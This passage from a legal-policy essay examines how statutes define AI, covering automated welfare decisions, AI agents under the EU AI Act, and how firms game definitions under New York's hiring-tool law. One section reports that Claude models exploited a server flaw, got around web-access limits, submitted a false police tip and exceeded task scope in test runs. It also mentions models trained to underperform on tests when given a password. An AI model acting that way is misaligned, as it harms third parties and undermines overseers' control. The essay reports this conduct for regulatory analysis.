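Both remedies came late. Michigan's court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency had stopped deciding cases without human review. In Australia, tribunals struck down income averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme stayed in place until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal can cancel one person's debt without stopping the program from issuing others. Many people never reached a tribunal. People in Michigan had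 30 days to contest a finding of fraud, and the state's Auditor General found that the agency had never notified many of them, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld.

A duty to test before launch could have worked much faster. If Michigan had checked 200 of the program's findings by hand before sending any letters, and 93 per cent were wrong, it would have found about 186 mistakes, probably within a few weeks. The AI Act requires this kind of testing for high-risk systems, but the same duty could also apply to software that has not learned from data.

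Still, a testing duty helps only if officials comply with it. An official investigation found that twelve current and former Australian public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt, partly by failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. Officials who didn't check whether the scheme was lawful might not have tested its accuracy either. A statute would have to make the test a condition for sending the first letter.

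The defence from administrative law also has a limit that neither scheme illustrates: it binds only public authorities, so it does not cover a private lender with an equally bad rules engine. The lender's customers would have to rely on contract, discrimination and data protection law instead, and how well those protect them varies by country.

### The model, a component or the whole product

Rules engines raise the question of whether a definition of AI should depend on learning at all. A product that contains a language model certainly involves learning, but it is hard to say which part of the product the test applies to.

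Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, examined how academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents use the two terms, and found that the boundary between them was often unclear. For today's neural networks, they propose defining an AI model as the trained numbers and the architecture, meaning the exact arithmetic that applies those numbers to an input. They propose defining an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs, and any configuration and other parts that connect them.

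Two questions help sort the parts of a typical chatbot: is the part a component of the product, and does it consist of trained numbers? The answer to both is yes for the model's weights. It is also yes for an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that a company adds to someone else's model to specialise it. A company's standing instructions for its chatbot are not part of the model. Neither is a database the chatbot consults, although the database can be part of the system. A filter that blocks certain outputs can fall on either side, since some are lists of forbidden words and others are trained.

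The result of a legal test can depend on which of these units the statute names. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Fixed rules refuse 700 because the applicant earns too little or lives abroad, and pass the other 300 to a language model, which accepts half. A template then turns "accept" or "refuse" into a letter. If the assessor predicts the fixed rules perfectly and the model 80 per cent of the time, she predicts the whole product correctly in 700 + 240 = 940 cases out of 1,000.

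| Unit that the statute names | Unpredictability test | Learned-logic test |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 80 per cent right, so covered | Covered |
| The last component before the customer (the template) | 100 per cent right, so not covered | Not covered |
| The whole product | 94 per cent right, so not covered | Covered, if one learned component is enough |

The 300 applicants whom the model judges are the same in every row. The easy cases raise the assessor's score for the product and hide the part she can't predict. An unpredictability test for whole products should therefore score each route through the product separately, and apply to the whole product if one route fails. A learned-logic test has less trouble here if it counts only components that affect the outcome. An inspector could check a component by replacing its output with a neutral value, such as a coin toss, rerunning past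 applications, and counting the decisions that change. In the example, replacing the model's answers would change about 150 decisions, while switching off a spelling corrector would change almost none.

The model is the wrong unit for some purposes. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit with AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model. As Sun and colleagues recount, the developers argued that the ability to write such text was inherent in the model. The court looked instead at what they had added, including the standing instructions, the safety settings and the design of the conversations. A regulator who examined only the model would have missed these choices. Fixed code can also decide what happens to a model's output. For example, a shopping site's model may rank products by what a customer probably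 wants, and then a rule about paid promotions moves an advertiser's product to the top.

The unit also affects the remedy, as the dispute over Clearview AI shows. Clearview is an American company that matches faces against billions of photographs from the web. A settlement in the United States restricted who could use its database of faces but not its recognition algorithm, which Clearview could keep selling. European, Canadian and Australian authorities objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to converting them into searchable data.

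Sun and colleagues recommend placing each duty on whoever controls the relevant part. The company that trained the model would document its training data, and the company that built the lending product would explain refusals. The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way, since Recital 97 holds that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Sun and colleagues' definitions are deliberately narrow, covering neural networks without settling whether a credit scorecard has a "model". If a law needs to reach products without a recognisable model, they recommend that the drafter add those products explicitly and not change the meaning of "model". This seems right, because engineers and judges would otherwise soon use the same word for different things.

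Many companies complicate matters by bundling trained weights with filters and instructions and selling the whole package as a model. A supplier shouldn't escape the duties on models by wrapping one in other software. Sun and colleagues agree that those duties still apply to any product that clearly contains a model, whatever else it includes.

### Why agents fit the European definition

Agents fit easily within the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, even though the Act never uses "agent" as a legal term. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent meets every element of the definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before each step and one that never asks. "Adaptiveness after deployment" fits an agent that keeps notes and changes its plan when a step fails. An agent also infers how to produce its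 outputs, because its language model learned how in training. And it influences its environment more directly than a chatbot does, since it can send an email, pay an invoice or delete a file.

An agent's legal duties then depend on its job. An agent that screens CVs carries all the duties of a high-risk system, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may also apply. An agent that summarises meetings has little more than transparency duties, even if it runs on the same model and similar code. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise suppliers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This advice also helps drafters, because a schedule of regulated actions, such as paying money or rejecting applicants, would separate harmless agents from dangerous ones better than any refinement of the word "AI".

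Other companies' tools cause some of the remaining problems, which start once the agent is at work. A recruitment agent might run on one firm's language model, search another firm's database of applicants, use a third firm's calendar and send rejections through a fourth firm's email service. If an applicant never hears back, the cause may be the model's ranking or a fault in the email service, and she can't tell which. The agent's supplier can't fully test it either, because any of the other firms may change its tool after the test. A learned-logic test covers the agent anyway, but nobody can tell from the agent's own development records why it acted as it did.

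Long tasks are also a problem, because an assessor may predict single steps well and still be unable to say how a task will end. Suppose she foresees each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and the steps are independent. Her chance of foreseeing the whole course of a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. When several agents work together, every message from one becomes an input to another, and the number of steps grows quickly. Two firms' purchasing agents might also push each other's prices up, even though each bids sensibly when tested alone. A statute that applies its test to each system separately doesn't cover that outcome unless it names the combination as a unit.

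An agent's behaviour can also drift, meaning that it changes during use. Suppose a customer-service agent saves a note whenever a refund ends a complaint quickly. After some months it may give refunds much more freely than at launch, though nobody has changed the model's weights. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear when accumulated notes amount to one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. The supplier could log each note and compare the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of cases every month. Drift matters more under an unpredictability test, where a result may become wrong within months, than under a learned-logic test, where an agent that has learned once remains covered.

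### What agents did on real websites

The table scores the agent as unpredictable without giving a reason, and recent incidents support that score. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions the company's Claude models took on live websites, some run by American government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

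Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, where the model filled in the tip form, stating that it might have information about the case. The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The model's instructions had prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

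Anyone who had known which page would come up could have foreseen the danger. But the page was random, so an assessor who had studied the model on other pages for thirty days would have been little better placed to foresee it. The unpredictability came from the environment as much as from the model. This is somewhat like the "unpredictable circumstances" in the American defence act of 2018, so that phrase seems more useful for agents than for thermostats. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

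The report lists examples of misbehaviour without giving their frequency in ordinary use. In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

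An assessor who had predicted "stays within scope" for every run would have been right 34 times out of 43, or 79 per cent, but would have foreseen none of the nine incidents. Even with these results, she couldn't tell which of the next 43 runs would go wrong. She could forecast the incident rate only roughly, because with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent, and it might be quite different with the safeguards on.

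For a law on accidents, the kind of event matters more than the particular run. After these publications, a developer who gives an agent live web access can hardly claim that nobody could foresee it submitting forms or going beyond its task. If "unpredictable" in the Accidents Act meant "of a kind nobody has seen before", the Act would cover less with each published incident. A drafter should therefore tie the test to particular results, as the sample clause does, and leave foreseeable kinds of harm to negligence law, where foreseeability counts against the developer.

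### Rules that a language model wrote

The tenth system is a rules engine whose code a language model wrote. Read literally, the AI Act's exclusion for "rules defined solely by natural persons" would not apply to it, even if a human programmer could have written the same code. Whether the exclusion applies should depend on what the model contributed, which varies a good deal.

Sometimes an official writes the rule and the model only translates it into code. For example, she types that a household of three qualifies if its monthly income is below 1,200 euros, and the model writes a line of code that checks this. The official defined the rule. The model did not, just as a compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into instructions for the chip, does not define the rules of a tax spreadsheet.

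The case is different if she asks the model to write sensible rules for spotting suspicious claims. The model may write a rule that flags anybody who has changed address three times in a year. No official picked the number three or thought of counting address changes. The rule presumably reflects patterns in the model's training text, but nobody can point to the records behind it, whereas the lender could point to its past loans.

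If the official also gives the model ten years of claims and asks for the rules that best separate honest claims from fraudulent ones, the engine is plainly learned. Poretschkin and Naeven put programs that learn explicit rules from data at Level 3a of their five levels, alongside the decision tree that set the bands for one of their scorecards. The engine is learned whether a decision-tree program or a language model found the rules.

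The learned-logic clause used for the table handles the first and last of these cases well, but it is unclear whether it covers the invented suspicion rules. The language model's developers fit its weights to data, but those weights aren't in the finished rules engine. A strict reader would say that no program set the number three "by fitting to data". A drafter who wants to include such rules could add *or if a trained model chose it*.

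There is a decent argument that human review can turn the model's rules into human ones. A minister who signs a regulation is responsible for it, and the law treats it as hers, even though her staff drafted every word. France's Conseil constitutionnel accepted something similar when it allowed algorithms to change as long as the authority controls and approves the changes. But the minister's staff are natural persons too, so the comparison doesn't fully satisfy the word "solely". It also depends on the minister understanding what she signs, and an official who approves 400 machine-written rules in four hours has an average of 36 seconds to understand each one.

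Review is more convincing if the reviewer has to find a source for every rule. Suppose 390 of the 400 rules restate a statute or a policy document. The other ten contain details the model added where the statute was vague, for instance that a "temporary" absence from home means no more than 28 days. The reviewer can't find the 28-day limit in any document, so she has to decide whether it is right, and someone is then accountable for it. A clause could read: *A rule counts as defined by a person if a named official has recorded the law, policy or decision that each of its conditions and numbers comes from.* The record would also help a claimant who wants to know why her five weeks in hospital counted against her.

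Without such a clause, a literal reading of "solely" would bring ordinary payroll software and tax spreadsheets within the definition as more programmers use language models, even though these programs would do the same thing as before. Courts would probably resist this, perhaps by asking whether a person decided the content of the rule, regardless of who typed it.

The origin of the code matters less to a claimant than it seems to. The term "automated decision" covers both benefits engines equally, and it should, since both refuse people without an official reading the file. People chose the averaging rule behind Robodebt, and a record of its author would not have helped the woman billed 5,850 dollars unless somebody had also checked whether the rule was right.

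## How a definition is gamed, and which clauses help

A company can legally escape a definition of AI by designing, describing or dividing its system so that the definition no longer fits, while the system does the same work as before. Legal scholars call this avoision, a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". Unlike evasion, which breaks the law in the hope that nobody notices, avoision obeys the law's wording but defeats its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) count conduct as avoision only if it also leaves the firm better off than compliance would.

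Their subject is the EU's AI Act, which gives firms a strong incentive to avoid its definition of AI. They cite estimates that making a system comply can cost as much as 400,000 euros, while the heaviest fines are 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A firm that stays outside the Act avoids the compliance costs without risking a fine.

Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new when they wrote. Most of their examples are hypotheses supported by analogies. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, and got similar crops that the rules didn't cover. AI firms could plausibly respond the same way to a definition based on a technique, but nobody has counted how many do.

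### Adding a person, a rule or a table

The cheapest move is to add a person. A recruitment company whose software rejects applicants can hire somebody to click "confirm" on each rejection, much as American telemarketers hired staff to click "Make Call". This targets laws on automated decisions. Yew and colleagues think it might also take a system outside the AI Act, since the Act requires some autonomy and software that only advises a person can't act alone. That argument looks weak, because Article 3(1) lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. But where the move does work, it can leave the danger in place, because people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice. A clause against it could read: *A person's involvement counts only if records made at the time show that she examined the case and could have changed the result.*

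A supplier can also put a layer of ordinary rules over a model. Suppose a model scores each CV from 0 to 100, and a short hand-written program invites everyone who scores above 70 and has a work permit. The supplier then tells the regulator that its product applies fixed rules. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing". A system built this way escapes a learned-logic test if the inspector examines only the program that issues the decision. The solution, as with the two credit scorecards, is to classify the system by whichever component affecting the outcome relies most on learned logic, which here is the model.

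A lookup table hides the model more thoroughly. Suppose a lender asks four questions, each with ten possible answers. It can run a neural network once on all 10,000 combinations, store the results and switch the network off. The software that handles applications then only finds the right row. This defeats an unpredictability test too, because an assessor who has the table can look up every answer. Twenty such questions would need an impractical 10²⁰ rows. But a company with five million people in its database can instead score them all every night and describe the daytime program as a database search.

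New York City's law on hiring tools deals with part of this problem. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, its exemption for spreadsheets, databases and data sets applies only if they don't automate or support decisions and don't materially affect people. A more direct clause would be: *Stored outputs of a system remain outputs of that system.*

### Dividing the decision and narrowing the output

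Several firms can share one decision. A scoring company rates a would-be tenant, a letting agent applies a cut-off to the rating, and the landlord signs the refusal. The scoring company says it only supplies information, the agent says it follows the landlord's instructions, and the landlord says he has never used any software. SCHUFA made the scoring company's argument and lost.

The AI Act encourages some of this because it puts the heaviest duties on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name. A provider can describe the system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it for anything riskier may take over those duties. A firm can also run the model outside the EU and have a person there turn its output into a decision about someone in the EU. Recital 22 extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, expressly to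 prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues point out that the firm could still argue that only a human decision crossed the border.

A clause could cover the firms jointly: *Organisations that contribute to the same decision operate one system, and the organisation that communicates the decision is responsible for any duty the others have not met.* That would be hard on the landlord unless the statute also let him demand the necessary documents from the scoring company.

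A supplier can escape an unpredictability test by narrowing the output that is tested. Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and the score sets the interest rate. An assessor predicts the exact score in 10 per cent of cases. The supplier then changes the official output to "low", "medium" or "high" risk, and she predicts it correctly in 92 per cent of cases. Under a 90 per cent threshold, the system now counts as predictable and falls outside the definition. But the pricing software still reads the exact score from a file, so applicants pay the same rates as before. The law should require the assessor to predict every output that affects what a person receives or pays, wherever in the system it arises. A lender that really stops using the scores and charges only three rates is not gaming the test, because its system has become more predictable.

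A cruder method is to make a system behave simply whenever it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars lowered their emissions when they were being tested. This is technically possible, since researchers have trained language models to perform at different levels on a test depending on a password in the prompt. It would be evasion rather than avoision, and it is harder if the assessor draws the test cases from real use.

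### Forty rules

The hardest move to answer is to rewrite a learned model as printed rules. Take a lender with records of 50,000 past loans:

1. A decision-tree program, of the kind that set the bands on Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, splits the records with one yes-or-no question after another. It stops after 39 questions. Each question adds one end point, so the tree has 40.
2. The lender prints each path through the tree as a rule. Rule 17 refuses anyone who earns less than 2,137.50 euros a month, has lived at the same address for less than 19 months, and already has two loans.
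3. It deletes the training code, the working copy of the data and all earlier versions of the tree.
4. Its board adopts the 40 rules as "lending policy", and programmers type them into a rules engine.

Every applicant gets the same answer as before.

| Test | While the lender uses the tree | After it adopts the rules and deletes the records |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability test | Not covered, because an assessor can follow the branches | Not covered |
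| Learned-logic test | Covered, because a program chose the questions and cut-offs | Still covered on its wording, but very hard to prove |
| Automated decision | Covered, if nobody reviews the refusals | Covered, on the same condition |

The lender gains only from the missing evidence, because the learned-logic clause proposed for credit scoring also covers a typed-out copy of that logic. Whether a clause covers such a copy depends on its wording, though. New York City's rules for hiring tools depend on whether a computer "identifies" the inputs and their importance, so an employer with printed rules could argue that a computer no longer does.

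A lender that starts with a neural network can defeat the unpredictability test as well. It trains a decision tree to imitate the network, prints the tree as a list of rules, and uses those rules instead of the network. The rules will differ from the network in some cases, but an assessor can now predict all of the lender's decisions. This seems the right result for a law on accidents but not for a law on biased data, because the rules preserve patterns from the old loans. One rule may refuse many recent immigrants who would have repaid, and nobody has a duty to check.

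Deleting the records still leaves some evidence. People rarely choose 2,137.50 euros as a limit, whereas a decision-tree program often puts its cut-off halfway between two values in the data. If the lender's accounts still contain the old loans, a regulator could run an ordinary decision-tree program on them. If the program produced most of the same 39 questions, the lender would struggle to attribute them to its managers' experience. Rounding the figure to 2,100 would hide one clue, but the combination of questions would remain.

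A duty to keep development records would be more effective than this detective work. Deleting the records would then itself be a breach, which turns avoision into evasion. If the statute also presumes that a rule was learned unless records show otherwise, a lender with no records is covered. The duty has to apply to everyone who automates lending decisions, whatever the technology, because otherwise the lender would answer that its policy isn't AI and so needed no records.

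A lender can print its tree without cheating. A credit committee might examine all 40 rules, drop the ones it can't justify and publish the rest, which would serve applicants better than code that nobody has read. One version of the clause proposed for machine-written rules would allow for this by asking for a recorded source for each condition and number.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

The best field evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators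 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

The law covers a tool only if it derives from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" and the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines both phrases. Its definition of the first is a learned-logic test, which requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance in order to improve accuracy. The department widened this test during drafting by dropping a requirement that developers had refined the tool by cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, according to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*.

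It made the other test narrow. A tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer ranks candidates by combining a software score with an interviewer's mark, the law applies when the score counts for 60 per cent, but probably not when each counts for 50 per cent, because the score no longer outweighs the interview.

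The official weights may mean little in practice. An employer might give interviews and software equal weight. If interviewers give everyone between 70 and 75 points while the software's scores run from 20 to 95, the interviews can change a candidate's total by at most 2.5 points and the software by up to 37.5, so the software still determines most of the ranking. A better rule would measure weight by its effect, for instance by counting how many places in the ranking change when the employer leaves out the software's score.

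An employer needs an audit if software alone decides who gets an interview, because the rules also cover early screening. But the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) observed that the rules appear to let employers skip the audit when their use of a tool's output falls outside the three cases. So one company may need an audit while another using the same software does not.

### What investigators found, and why it doesn't prove gaming

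In late 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites, looking for the audits and notices that the law requires. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

The study doesn't show that the other 95 per cent broke or dodged the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have put the audit somewhere the students didn't find. Notices can also go out by email. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the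 law. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an absent audit is a breach.

Their follow-up survey hints at how often scope was the reason. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, and the 365 that didn't reply may be quite different. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

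There is better evidence that companies hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, which is an ordinary breach of the law rather than avoision. Employers have a clear incentive to hide a poor ratio, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination and the law offers them no protection in return for publishing it.

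Later counts are larger but have the same limits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published by November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store CVs, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies should have published audits. The paper also cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition, which suggests that the most effective gaming may happen before a law takes effect.

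### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

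Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. The comparison therefore shows how carelessly the city checked employers that accepted the law, but not how many others had wrongly classified themselves as exempt. To find that out, an inspector would have to look at software whose owner says it isn't covered, and the city rarely asked its own technology office for help in deciding which tools were covered.

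The city accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the technology office and watch demonstrations of the tools. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody complained about. This is a serious gap, because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists.

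Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. The city council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

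### Claiming AI that isn't there

Some firms have the opposite incentive, because the AI label attracts customers and investors. They market products as AI when people or hand-written rules do most of the work, which is known as AI washing. A definition that relied on suppliers' own descriptions would therefore cover some ordinary software and miss some learned software, depending on whether the supplier cared more about sales or about avoiding regulation.

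Firms may also comply with laws that don't apply to them, because they are cautious, want a good reputation, or were persuaded by an auditor selling its services. A count of published audits in New York City may therefore include employers the law doesn't cover, while missing covered employers that haven't published one.

A regulator can use the two incentives against each other. A statute could provide that *a supplier that has described a product as AI to customers or investors must prove that it is not*. A firm would then have to weigh the sales pitch against the exemption. Makers of rule-based software who advertise it as AI would bear some extra cost, but they could avoid it by advertising accurately.

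### Clauses about purpose and effect

A general anti-circumvention clause might read: *An arrangement whose main purpose is to take a system outside this Act does not affect how the Act applies to it.* Many countries have comparable clauses in their tax laws. Such a clause covers moves that nobody has thought of yet, but a regulator must prove a purpose, and several of the moves also have legitimate purposes. Printed rules are easier to explain than a model, for example, and lawmakers usually want companies to have a person review decisions. A cautious company might avoid both because of the clause.

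Yew and colleagues suggest that EU lawmakers clarify, in an amendment or in technical standards, that systems with human or rule-based layers still fall under the AI Act. This would give companies a clear answer, but only about the workarounds it names.

A clause can also depend on effect: *A system that replaces a covered system and gives substantially the same results remains covered.* The 40 rules agree with the lender's tree in every case, so they would stay covered without proof of motive. But the regulator would need a copy of the old system to make the comparison. The clause would also miss a supplier that trained its tree in private and sold only the printed rules, because that supplier would never have had a covered system to replace.

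### Clauses about components and records

Classifying a system by its most learned component covers a model with a layer of rules on top. It also covers the lookup table, if the statute counts whatever produced the stored results. It does not cover the 40 rules, because no learned component remains. It also covers more systems each year as suppliers build models into ordinary office software, so the limit to components that affect the outcome is essential.

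A presumption of coverage, backed by a duty to keep records, is the only one of these clauses that deals well with the 40 rules. It burdens honest firms with simple software, but a record for 40 rules would take only about a page. For each rule, the lender would note who chose it, when, and what reason or data they relied on. The lender should keep the record for as long as it uses the rule, and then until applicants can no longer sue. A statute could exempt businesses that make only a few such decisions a year, so that a bakery hiring two assistants needn't document how it sorts applications.

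A dishonest lender could fake minutes in which its committee chose 2,137.50 euros. But several people would have to sign the false document, and far fewer companies would probably do that than would delete a file.

### Lists that a regulator can update

Lawmakers can also put a list in the statute and let a regulator amend it. A list of techniques is easy to game, because a supplier can rename a technique or switch to a similar one. A list of uses is harder to game, because it is hard to describe refusing a loan as anything else.

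After the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, within constitutional limits. The decision ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear wording, so Cavello and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude from it that lawmakers can no longer leave definitions to agencies. A safe clause would grant the power expressly and set a criterion for using it: *The Commission may by rule add a use to this list if software for that use significantly affects people's access to work, housing, credit or health care.* The decision concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't directly limit a city department such as New York's.

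New York City's experience suggests that a regulator with the power to update a definition can also narrow it. The city's statute left "substantially assist" undefined, and the department chose a meaning that leaves many employers outside the law. Companies will lobby the regulator as they lobbied the lawmakers. A statute could let the regulator add to the list but require the legislature to approve any removal.

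### Giving the definition less to decide

Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by tying the law to the system's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, regardless of how it was built or how the employer uses it. An employer could then no longer avoid the law by using a token reviewer, a layer of rules, a lookup table or a set of printed rules. But the law would also cover a simple points table, so its duties would have to be light enough for an employer who uses only that.

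From October 2027, Connecticut's law will cover any technology that processes personal data if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The definition applies whether or not the software learned anything, though employers can still dispute whether a factor is "substantial". They have less to gain from doing so because the law requires written notice to applicants and employees but no bias audit.

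A statute this wide could still copy the AI Act by applying a learned-logic test only to the training-data duty. A lender that rewrote its decision tree as 40 rules would then escape that duty but would still have to test its decisions, explain its refusals and keep its records. For many lenders, escaping one duty would not justify the trouble of disguising the model.
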